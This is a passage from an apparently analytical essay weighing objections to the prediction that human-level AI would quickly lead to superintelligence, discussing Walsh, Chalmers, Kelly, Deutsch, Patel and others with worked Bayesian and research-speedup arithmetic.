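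Larson recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of an atomic bomb, and that Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could happen within a day. Larson takes this as a warning not to bet against science, but he adds that chain reactions came out of theories physicists could test, while the idea that minds will evolve out of technology is not testable. His criticism is fair when applied to people who merely extend a historical curve and move the predicted date whenever it passes, but less fair when applied to a claim about how much better the next AI system will be if AI does more of the research, since researchers can measure that.

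The forum commenter goes too far, however, in calling the argument vacuous. Failure is good evidence that something is impossible if the attempts would probably have succeeded had it been possible. For centuries inventors tried hard to build perpetual motion machines, and they had the wheels, weights and magnets their designs called for, so their failures were a reason to think such machines impossible even before physicists could explain why. But before the 1940s hardly anyone tried to build an artificial mind, and those who did had no programmable computer, so their failure is weak evidence that it can't be done.

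A simple formula shows what happens if we ignore this. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky explains Laplace's rule of succession while discussing another of Chollet's arguments. After *M* successes and *N* failures, the rule gives the next trial a probability of success of

(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2).

Applied to ten billion lives with no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next person about a one in ten billion chance of designing a greater mind. This estimate assumes that everyone has the same chance of success. A Roman farmer and a research team with a data centre do not, so the farmer's failure is almost no evidence about whether the team will fail.

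### A worked example

Bayes' rule makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. To compare two hypotheses, take the odds between them and multiply by how much more probable the evidence is on one than on the other. Here are the hypotheses:

- Humans cannot build a superintelligence, whatever tools they have.
- Humans can build one, given computers and decades of organised research.

The two hypotheses are that humans cannot build a superintelligence and that they can, but need computers and decades of research. Each starts with a probability of 50%. The first piece of evidence is that nobody built a superintelligence before 1950. Failure was certain under both hypotheses, because people had neither the computers nor the decades of research by then. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probabilities stay at 50%, whether ten billion people had lived by then or ten trillion.

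The years since 1950 are more informative. Suppose that if humans can build superintelligence, the work takes between 50 and 150 years from that date, with every length equally likely. By 2026, 76 years have passed, and the chance of not having finished yet is 74%. If humans cannot build it, the chance is 100%. Starting from even odds that they can, the odds fall to 0.74:1, a probability of about 43%. On these assumptions, the lack of success since 1950 should lower our confidence by seven percentage points. Earlier human history should not lower it at all, because the work is assumed to start in 1950.

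The absence of superintelligence so far is much stronger evidence against a third hypothesis, that anyone with human-level intelligence has a one-in-a-million chance of building a superintelligence in a lifetime, without computers or a research field. If that were true, ten billion lives should have produced about ten thousand successes. The probability of seeing none is so small that we can discard the hypothesis, even if we were nearly certain of it beforehand. The objection works against this hypothesis because so many people have lived.

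To choose between "cannot" and "can, with computers and decades of research", we need evidence that is more likely under one than the other. AI systems have overtaken the best people at Go and proved long-standing conjectures. Someone might judge such results three times as likely if humans can build a superintelligence as if they cannot, which would raise the probability of "can" from 43% to about 69%. A sceptic might reply that machines were always going to excel at problems with checkable answers, and put the factor at only 1.2, which would raise the probability to 47%. Both factors are guesses, but the disagreement is at least about machines rather than people who lived before computers. "Cannot" would become much more plausible if AI levelled off just below the best experts and stayed there for decades while developers kept adding computers and researchers.

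None of this settles whether superintelligence would come quickly after human level. That depends on how much AI speeds up the research that improves it, and whether the effect grows as the models get better, which the history of human intelligence can't show. Salvaggio reports an early attempt by METR to measure the speedup. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they previously had in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. METR stressed the uncertainty of its estimate, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. If the speedup stayed near twofold as models improved, that would suggest faster but ordinary progress. If it kept rising with each new model, that would be evidence for the feedback loop.

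### Whether human level is a tipping point

Even if people can build machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines may not be able to start an intelligence explosion. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argues for this possibility. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that runaway growth in intelligence will follow.

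People usually treat human level as special because machines at that level could take over the design of smarter machines. The slowness of humans would then no longer hold development back, as Vinding (2020) describes the idea in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Walsh objects that this assumes what it sets out to show, because we may be intelligent enough to design a machine that surpasses us, and that machine may still be unable to set off runaway growth. He also cites Copernicus and Darwin, who taught us that we are less special than we had thought.

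The best reason for caring about human-level AI is that humans do AI research, so human level is where machines could start to replace the researchers. The appeal to Copernicus doesn't affect this reason, because the same would be true of any species that did the research, whether or not its intelligence was special in nature. But Walsh is right that replacing the researchers would not necessarily start an intelligence explosion, especially if the machines cost as much as the people.

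In an extract from his book *2062* published by Scroll.in, Walsh argues that a tipping point is unlikely to lie below human intelligence, because we could then probably simulate a machine of that level today and use it to start the process. He concludes that it must lie at our level or above, perhaps far above. In that case we might not be clever enough to build a machine that reaches it.

The first half of this is doubtful. People are cleverer than mice, but that doesn't mean they know how to simulate a mouse's brain. And Muehlhauser and his co-author Anna Salamon, whom Vinding quotes, put the tipping point where a machine becomes better than humans at designing AI, which could happen while it is still below human level at other things. The second half is harder to dismiss. Engineers don't need to reach a distant tipping point in one jump, because each generation of tools can help them build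 the next, but they might stop short of it if the gains shrink along the way.

Another of Walsh's reasons for doubt is that being good at a task differs from being good at learning. His example is Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people. Getting better at transcription did not improve the algorithm that trained it, and people made the later improvements to such algorithms by thinking hard. This was a fair description of AI at the time, but it fits less well now that AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and run experiments on other AI systems, although writing code is only part of finding a better way to learn.

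The tipping point could be something other than a level of intelligence, such as how many ideas a mind produces in response to each one it receives. Turing compared minds to atomic piles, the early nuclear reactors. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may develop a single idea into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, and acknowledged that the analogy was not a proof.

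If each idea leads on average to 0.9 further ideas, one idea produces a chain of about ten, including the first, before the chain ends. If each leads to 1.1, the expected number of ideas grows without limit. A small difference in the quality of minds can therefore make a large difference to how many ideas they produce. But an engineer can also make a nuclear pile critical by adding more of the same uranium. Similarly, a large group of minds might sustain a chain of discoveries that would die out in any one of them, which is roughly how science already works.

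*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from the mathematics of growth. Whether AI progress explodes depends heavily on the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to a better one. Growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Two equally intelligent systems could therefore have quite different effects if one could build its successor in a week and the other had to wait a year for new chips. So Walsh is probably right that no particular level of intelligence marks the tipping point, and it is unsafe to assume that the tipping point lies either at human level or far above it.

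### What survives of the objection

The objection defeats the claim that human-level intelligence is enough by itself to produce superintelligence immediately. Billions of people have had such intelligence without producing superintelligence. Anyone who argues that machines will soon far surpass us because they will match us has to name something the machines would have that those people lacked.

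Chalmers distinguishes AI from humans by whether the method of creating them is extendible, meaning that it can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Parents cannot choose to have a child with a much larger brain and memory, while AI developers can train a larger network on more data. Because nobody knows how to upgrade humans, human history provides little evidence about what would happen with human-level AI that engineers can upgrade.

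A reader named Carl made much the same point in a comment on Econlib (2013). He wrote that we can already rewrite and improve software, and that if we ever build human-level AI, we will have done so through research and development. Superintelligence would then be "just a matter of continuing a bit further", with cheaper and faster AI labour to help. Humans did not reach their level of intelligence through research, so they had no such programme to continue. But this argument assumes that the research doesn't get much harder beyond human level, and the human record has no bearing on whether it does.

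## How a human-level machine would differ from a human being

The main reply to the objection is that a human-level machine would have advantages that no person has. One is that developers can improve the method that produces it, whereas human reproduction, as Chalmers remarks, cannot be improved to produce geniuses. Parents of ten children have no way to give an eleventh a much better brain, but a company that has trained ten neural networks can compare them and use the design choices that worked to build a better eleventh.

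Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible. He also considers improving adult brains with drugs, surgery or implants. But brain tissue works slowly and the brain's architecture may also impose limits, so he expects such enhancement to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. Genetic engineers would also have to wait about twenty years for each generation to grow up before it could help design the next.

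The contrast does not cover AI made by copying a brain into software, a method that Chalmers concedes is not clearly extendible either. A perfect copy of a chip designer would be no better at designing chips than the original. But engineers could run emulated brains in large groups on fast hardware, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works. So a machine could be exactly as intelligent as one person, with no method for making it more intelligent, and still do things no person can because it is software.

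### What software can do that a brain cannot

*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), a reply to Walsh, lists several advantages of machines over humans. Software needs no sleep or holidays, and it can run faster than a brain. Engineers can copy and edit it, and programs may be able to pass complex concepts to one another directly.

The most obvious advantage is that a machine can be copied. It takes about twenty-five years to raise and educate a researcher. Once a company has one AI researcher, it can have a thousand as soon as it can pay for the computers, and they can all be copies of the best one. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects companies to be able to run many millions of human-level AIs, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people, whereas a leading laboratory has a few hundred researchers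 and engineers. The figure depends on how many chips companies own by then and how much computing each copy needs.

Copying a human-level machine would add workers who all think alike. Suppose a researcher misses one error in ten when checking a colleague's work. If three such researchers check independently, all three will miss an error only one time in a thousand. Three identical copies with the same blind spots may still miss one in ten. Giving each copy different instructions or training would help, though probably less than hiring three people who trained in different places.

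Higher speed helps most with work that has to be done in order, which a company cannot divide among copies of the AI. But thinking faster doesn't shorten every step of a project. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and programming and four for training runs. An AI that thinks ten times as fast finishes the thinking and programming in 0.6 weeks, but the training runs still take four, so the project takes 4.6 weeks and could never take less than four, however fast the AI thinks.

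Not needing rest gives a machine only a limited advantage. A machine that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, nearly five times the 1,840 hours of someone who works forty hours a week for 46 weeks, and that gain comes only once. Persistence may matter more, because a machine can try the two-hundredth variation of an idea as carefully as the first. But the extra hours are wasted if it can't tell that an approach has failed. The AI agents that tackled questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers in the summer of 2026 had this weakness.

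Machines could also share what they learn. When an experienced engineer retires, her employer loses much of what she knew. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, so a company can train one network on the records of a thousand copies' work and then give all of them the new weights. Today's models mostly don't learn on the job as an employee does, so the sharing has to wait for the next round of training. Copies can share only what at least one of them has had the chance to learn, so even a million copies would have no experience of running factories to share if none of them had run one.

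The freedom to alter and test one's own design bears most directly on the objection. Yampolskiy notes that human programmers also have access to their own source code, their DNA, but do not understand how it produces their intelligence. They cannot edit it quickly either. An AI doing research could copy itself, change one thing in the copy, give both versions the same thousand problems and keep whichever did better, which nobody can do with a brain. AI systems already have some of this freedom. Older automatic tuning tools, such as Google's Vizier, searched among settings that a person had defined, but today's coding agents can rewrite the training program, form a theory about the result and test it.

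Designers can also make large changes. A process that makes only small improvements may get stuck at a design that no small change improves, even though much better designs exist. Chalmers calls the alternative "hill-leaping", in which a designer sees a promising kind of design that is very different from the current one and goes straight to it.

A machine with access to its own code would still have to work out which changes to make. Nobody can read a network's weights the way a programmer reads a program. Small experiments can mislead, because a change that helps a small network may not help a large one, and changes that work separately may not work together. Walsh adds that human IQ, measured on a fixed scale, has risen only slowly over the past century, and suggests that electronic brains may also struggle to improve quickly. This comparison seems weak, because people could not redesign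 their brains.

### A laboratory with a hundred times the staff

A hypothetical example shows how much copying could speed up research. Suppose a laboratory employs 2,000 researchers. That number is realistic. The policy writer Dean Ball, whose essay the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12* recommended in early 2026, put the workforces of the leading American laboratories in the single-digit thousands and expected AI to enlarge them within a year or two. Now suppose 198,000 AIs, each as good as one of these researchers, join the staff, making the workforce a hundred times as large. If the pace of research grows with the square root of the workforce, research runs ten times as fast, and a year's work takes about five weeks.

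The square root is an assumption. More generally, if the pace of research grows with the workforce raised to the power λ (lambda), a hundredfold workforce makes research 100^λ times as fast. If λ is 1, each added worker contributes as much as the earlier ones. The value of λ is lower if added workers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.

| λ | Pace compared with before | Time needed for a year's progress at the old pace |
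|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 115 days |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 37 days |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 12 days |
| 1 | 100 times | 4 days |

The same 198,000 copies could therefore make research about three times as fast or a hundred times as fast, so we can't predict the speedup well from the number of copies alone.

Making researchers faster wastes less effort than adding more of them. If the original 2,000 researchers all thought ten times as fast, and nothing outside the group held them up, they would also hold meetings, find mistakes and build on each other's results ten times as fast. Research would then run at ten times the old pace. With a λ of 0.5, reaching that pace at normal speed would take 200,000 researchers and ten times as much thinking.

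Suppose the laboratory also has a fixed supply of computing power for experiments, and the 2,000 people were already using all of it to run 1,000 a week. After the copies arrive, the laboratory produces ideas ten times as fast but still runs only 1,000 experiments a week. If each advance takes as many experiments as before, research goes no faster. If the larger workforce plans so well that each advance takes a third as many, research goes three times as fast. It then makes no difference whether λ is 0.5 or 1, because the laboratory has more good ideas than it can test. If running the copies takes up half the computing power, only 500 experiments a week are left, and the threefold speedup drops to one and a half times the original pace.

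This is probably too pessimistic, because researchers who are short of computing power can do more theory or learn from smaller experiments. Economists use growth models to try to estimate how far they can do this. Even a tenfold speedup would be only a single jump to a faster pace, at which the laboratory makes ten years' progress in one. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, which happens only if the better AIs that come out of this work more than make up for the growing difficulty of the research.

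### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh doubts that speed brings intelligence. He adapts Vinge's remark about a dog's mind run at high speed, arguing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh accepts that faster computers have helped AI by letting it learn from more data. But a person's intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, and he finds it unclear whether a higher clock speed could replace them.

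Yampolskiy replies that nobody has done the experiment. He argues that a dog's brain is a neural network very similar to ours, and that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training. He also points out that IQ tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. Similarly, he says, an old Intel 286 processor cannot recognise live speech but could if it ran faster.

These replies mostly miss Walsh's point. Someone may score higher on a timed test only because they had time to finish it. A faster processor can recognise speech because a programmer has already worked out how, but the dog may have no way of representing a chess position, however long it thinks.

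A human-level researcher is not in the dog's position, though, because people have been finding better ways to build AI for decades. If a group of them would need fifty years to design a mind more intelligent than their own, the same group working ten times as fast would need five, provided that their experiments also ran ten times as fast. The dog argument matters only if human-level minds could never produce such a design, however long they worked.

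The argument does help to separate two meanings of "more than human". Shanahan (2012) reserves the phrase "significantly greater cognitive sophistication" for AI that could not be produced just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. By that standard, the 200,000 researchers in the example would not be significantly more sophisticated than humans, although they might find a kind of mind that is.

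### Compilers and knobs

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a broader case in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 essay in the *New Yorker*. He concluded that the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes "less plausible" the more we examine the assumptions behind it. Olsen quotes this conclusion in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Like Walsh, Chiang doubts that running a human-level program faster would be enough. He also questions whether intelligence has "knobs", settings someone could turn up to make a mind more intelligent without understanding how it works.

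Chiang compares self-improving AI with a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a processor. A compiler can also translate its own source code. If it produces fast code, the new version of the compiler will run faster than the old one. But the new version follows the same translation rules and produces the same code, so translating the compiler again brings no further improvement.

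Chiang's comparison with a compiler is a good warning against assuming that any program able to work on itself will keep getting better. It fits AI research less well, because an AI researcher would invent new methods, while a compiler never invents a new rule of translation. Chiang would be right about a machine that could only apply the methods it started with.

His doubt about knobs is fair for people, since nobody knows of a safe change to an adult brain that would make someone much more intelligent. But developers have found something much like knobs for machines. They can enlarge a network, train it on more data or let it work longer on each answer, and the results usually improve, though nobody can explain in detail why. Each of these changes costs money. If every equal gain in ability took ten times as much computing power, three more gains would take a thousand times as much, and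 even the richest company would soon have to stop and look for a better design.

### Patel and his critics

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research suits the strengths machines already have. He starts from mathematics, where AI had just taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the problem without those abilities.

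He thinks their absence matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, and often value a conjecture mainly for the theory it inspires, whereas AI companies will use a method that nobody understands if it makes training cheaper or models more capable. Patel expects a lot of progress to come from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, both of which machines are very good at. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which was published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, partly because many researchers already knew about its main component, a technique called attention.

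A machine that had read everything and never got tired might have saved those two years. But Douglas can pick out the right combination because he already knows which one worked. Researchers in 2015 could have combined known ideas in thousands of ways, and testing them all would have taken a lot of computers.

Eleven days later, Patel answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a conversation with his colleague Max Farrens. A reader named Jim, who uses AI at work every day, said he had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel conceded that current AIs are worse than people at almost everything and lack basic learning abilities that a worker needs. He said GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job, though it is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything. He expects that AI that is good at the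 narrow job of AI research will produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the resulting systems will be capable of a much wider range of work.

Cindy Wu raised a harder problem, which is that researchers who improve a system by trial and error need a way to measure improvement. She argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He also suggested testing how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He argued that a better learning method tends to help well beyond the task that inspired it. For example, the transformer's inventors wanted to improve translation, but their design also works well for generating images.

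Farrens then asked where the data would come from. Patel described a study he had done with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The public datasets had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which did not require expertise in any other field. An AI that could do these researchers' jobs could therefore improve the data as well as the design.

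This is useful evidence that machines could improve more of the process than just the network. But the datasets were for pre-training, and Wu's problem is worse in the later stages of training, when models practise particular kinds of work. Someone has to decide what counts as good work in a hospital or a law firm. Even within AI research, it is much easier to measure whether a model predicts text better than whether it has become better at judging which experiment deserves a month of computing time.

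### What the objection still shows

If a human-level machine has all these advantages, they support the prediction of superintelligence at least as much as its level of intelligence does. Without them, even an AI as good as the best AI researcher would contribute only about as much as one more excellent researcher, and human history would be a fair guide to what would happen next.

Speed, tirelessness and ease of copying are not enough by themselves to produce an intelligence explosion. A pocket calculator has all three, but no number of calculators will design a better one. The machines would also need to be good enough at research to design better successors.

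The objection also still has some force against forecasts that rely on numbers alone. Millions of human scientists already share their results, and they have made a great deal of progress without producing a superintelligence. A forecaster who expects 200,000 AIs to produce one within a year or two needs to explain why. Part of the explanation is that most of those scientists have never worked on AI, and 200,000 researchers would be an enormous increase for a laboratory that now employs a few thousand.

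## The view that intelligence is not a single scale

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all write as if intelligence were a quantity that a machine can have more or less of. Their readers tend to picture a single scale, with mice near the bottom, people some way up and superintelligence far above. Some sceptics deny that there is such a scale. If they are right, there is no single human level for machines to reach and then pass, and it is less clear what the prediction of superintelligence means.

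### Kelly's squirrels

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single scale. He objects to graphs like Bostrom's, which plot intelligence as one rising line, as if it were loudness. He compares them to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, with humans above bacteria. He rejects that ladder because every living species has come through the same three billion years of successful reproduction.

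Kelly lists eight animals, including an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a squirrel, and asks how we would rank them by intelligence. Nobody has a measure that could rank them. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects AI to bring many new kinds of mind that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

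Some comparisons of intelligence make sense even without a single scale. Suppose Ann scores 9 out of 10 in mathematics and 4 in law, while Ben scores 4 and 9. We can't say which of them is more intelligent until we decide how much each subject counts. But a machine that scores 10 in both beats them however we weigh the subjects. The prediction of superintelligence is that machines will beat people in this way, so it has a fairly clear meaning even if intelligence has many dimensions.

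Kelly therefore needs his other argument, that no single machine will be better than us at everything. He writes that engineers always face trade-offs, and that a Swiss army knife does many jobs but none of them very well. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

But trade-offs are strictest when the budget is fixed. An engineer who can spend twice as much can often improve both the blade and the corkscrew, and AI companies can also spend more to build a larger system. A general model can also pass a chess position to a specialised chess program. The prediction doesn't require one machine to excel at everything, either. If one system surpassed the best chemists and another the best programmers, chemistry and programming would change about as much as if one system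 did both. Today's language models are also evidence against Kelly's view, since the same model can translate, write programs and prove theorems, though its abilities are uneven.

Kevin Kelly makes a stronger point about measurement. He asked AI experts for evidence that the intelligence of AI was growing exponentially, and they agreed that they had no metric for it. Ray Kurzweil, who is known for predicting exponential growth, told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels arrive at a steady rate. Whether progress looks explosive depends on the scale used to measure it. A score that goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 seems to explode, but its logarithm goes from 1 to 2 to 3. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. Anyone who forecasts an intelligence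 explosion should therefore specify which measure they expect to grow explosively.

Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can then create an even greater one. If such a mind is possible, the lack of a single scale of intelligence does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Kelly admits that he could be wrong and thinks some kind of singularity is possible but highly unlikely.

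### An explosion without a scale of intelligence

Chalmers had prepared for this objection in 2010 by restating his argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. He replaces it with two abilities. One, G, is useful for building AI. The other, H, is something we care about for its own sake. The argument then runs:

1. A system with more G can build systems with at least proportionately more G.
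2. People can build a system with more G than they have themselves.
3. A large enough gain in G brings any given gain in H.
4. So, absent defeaters, G will rise far above the human level, and H will rise with it.

Let G be skill at programming and H skill at designing drugs. Suppose the best human programmers score 100 and can write an AI that scores 120. This AI has 1.2 times their skill, so by the first premise it can write a program at least 1.2 times as good as the best they could write, scoring at least 144. That program can write one that scores at least 173, and so on. After 26 generations, programming skill is more than a hundred times the human level.

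Drug design may improve more slowly than programming. If a hundredfold gain in drug design requires a thousandfold gain in programming, the drug design gain takes 38 generations instead of 26. The calculation doesn't assume that programming and drug design are the same ability, or that they share a scale with writing poetry.

The link between G and H can also be indirect. A programmer who plays chess badly can write a program that beats the world champion, so G only has to include the ability to build systems that have H. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness, and he leaves open how strong it is.

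This seems a good answer to Kelly. Some abilities matter much more than others, and a forecaster can concentrate on those. For example, we can't match a squirrel's memory for where it buried its acorns, but we can map the wood or cut it down. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also worried that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred to be accurate. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about.

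The restated argument is no less vulnerable to diminishing returns, because its first premise is the proportionality thesis applied to programming. Kelly could also ask whether programming is a single skill. It includes writing code, finding faults in it and knowing which programs are worth writing, and a machine might be superb at writing code but poor at judging which programs are worth writing. One way to avoid this problem is to measure results with a single number, such as how capable an AI system a team can build in a year on a fixed budget, whatever mix of skills the work takes.

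### Deutsch's universal explainers

Kelly thinks the human mind is narrow, but David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks it is completely general. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, machines could be faster than us and remember more, but they could not understand anything that we could never understand.

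Deutsch divided his reasons into hardware and software in a 2022 interview with Patel, *David Deutsch*. The hardware argument relies on a result from the theory of computing, that any computer with a certain small set of basic operations can carry out every computation that any other can, given enough time and memory. People can perform those operations too, with pencil and paper or in their heads. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, infers that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, limited only by speed and memory, and he expects technology to equalise both.

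The software half concerns concepts. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers him in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that opens the forum thread *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. He argues that computers can make up for a lack of speed or memory. If we lack something that no computer could supply, then part of the world cannot be explained, and Deutsch considers that no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

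In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast conversation, Deutsch applied this view to the prediction of superintelligence. He sees no reason why having artificial general intelligences would be better than having more humans. There are already billions of humans, he said, and most of their creativity goes to waste. He argued that a very fast artificial mind would just be a mind with a fast computer, which a human can have too.

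He also doubts that copying such a mind would help much. People are economically valuable because they differ, so a second, identical Deutsch would compete with the first for the same job. This is hard to reconcile with his view that most differences in ability between people come from what they have learned and what interests them. On that view, two copies that spent five years studying different subjects would no longer be identical, and each could do work that the other couldn't.

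### A thousand years with pencil and paper

Being able to understand something in principle may be of little use if it takes a thousand years. A machine that thinks 365,000 times as fast as a team of physicists could find in a day a theory that would take the team a thousand years. Deutsch may be right that nothing in the theory is beyond the physicists, but that wouldn't help a government that had to decide within a week whether to rely on it.

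Deutsch accepts that speed limits what we can work out. He told Patel that some travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. He replies that people can use the same fast hardware as the machines. But a faster computer doesn't make its user read faster. At 250 words a minute, reading an argument of ten million words would take about four months of full-time work.

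Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. One contributor to the forum thread replied that Einstein could use what he had written only because he read it and reasoned further in his own head. The contributor added that someone could build a vast computer that simulated a mind and still not understand what that mind was thinking. The contributor accepted that a person whose brain was slowly expanded might come to understand anything, but said the expanded person could not explain it to their original self, just as an adult could not explain to a kindergartner how group theory relates to semiconductors.

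Patel also disputes that the speed and memory of human brains can be expanded easily. AI companies, by contrast, can add chips whenever they can pay for them. In a similar objection about universal computation, Kelly argues that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time, and that in real life taking too long can be fatal.

In one small case, a machine has already produced a result that people don't fully understand. Fortune (2026) reported on an AI solution to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The mathematician Akhil Mathew said that people could check the result was correct, but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why. Deutsch would expect mathematicians to find that story eventually. But if AI produces such results faster than people can explain them, the number of unexplained results will grow, even though people could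 explain any one of them.

Minds can all be universal and still differ in intelligence. Chalmers pointed out to another critic, Selmer Bringsjord, that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class of computer, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. The mouse example does not count against Deutsch's view, because he thinks that explaining things requires a particular kind of program, which mice lack. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron.

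Deutsch has more difficulty explaining differences between people. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, what holds people back is their software, by which he means their culture, knowledge and interests. Even if he is right, this should encourage people who predict superintelligence, because engineers might be able to copy the software that set Einstein apart and perhaps improve on it.

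Deutsch also argues in his 2019 essay that our ancestors were capable of invention for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing. He thinks creativity evolved because it helped people copy their elders, which requires guessing what the elders are trying to do, and that societies then suppressed anyone who tried something new. This is a conjecture about people who left few traces, but their slow progress needs explaining. His account suggests that human-level intelligence produces rapid progress only in a culture that allows it. AIs doing research would start out in such a culture, with all of modern science to draw on, so prehistory is a poor guide to how fast they would work.

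Still, Deutsch thinks that training a mind with rewards and punishments would damage its creativity. He says large language models have perhaps doubled his writing speed, but he considers them almost the opposite of a general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. The Jacobian result would not pass this test, because Mathew had suggested the problem.

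### Companies as superintelligences

Another group of sceptics think we already have superintelligence. The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, argued in a November 2025 talk that it has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* lists his examples as corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things that no individual can. He also cites kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management. Managers gave workers on the line carefully chosen information about the whole production process, and the workers became better at improving their own part of it. Weyl sees AI as another way of extending such relationships between people, and thinks that AI built to work apart from people is dangerous and less useful.

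The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, described Intel as a superintelligence of this kind that improves itself. Intel uses computers to design chips, and better chips let those computers run more detailed simulations and take over more of the design work, which leads to better chips. Yet this did not produce explosive growth. Naam wrote in 2010 that Intel's growth was slowing, as was Google's, because large companies tend to grow more slowly than small ones.

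Intel is good evidence that a feedback loop does not have to lead to runaway growth. But Naam was measuring the growth of companies, and chips improved exponentially for decades. Intel's loop also included hundreds of human engineers who did not think faster when the chips improved. The prediction of superintelligence is about what would happen if machines did the engineers' work too. Vinding replies that even with a million times as many software developers, other bottlenecks, such as chip production and energy, would soon appear.

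Vinding also distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals, which depends on tools as well as brains. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he writes, our cars would drive no faster and our power stations would produce no more energy. People would presumably start designing better ones, but they would have to build them with existing factories.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say that people have always used technology to extend their abilities, so biology does not fix what humans can do. They think AI should be compared with people who have good tools, including AI, and they expect it to far outperform such people on few real-world tasks. For example, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections.

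Comparing AI with people who use AI is fairer than comparing it with unaided people, but people with AI will outperform AI alone only while the people contribute something. A doctor improves the results if the AI alone diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and the two together diagnose 95%. But if the AI alone reaches 99% and the doctor sometimes overrules it when it is right, the pair may do worse than the AI alone.

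Calling companies superintelligent also leaves open how fast intelligence will grow. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored time. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in three centuries. That might take people beyond today's human level, but not as far beyond it as we are beyond mice. Chalmers thought economic and cultural growth were more powerful, but he saw little reason to expect them to produce such a leap within centuries either.

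### Forecasting without a ladder

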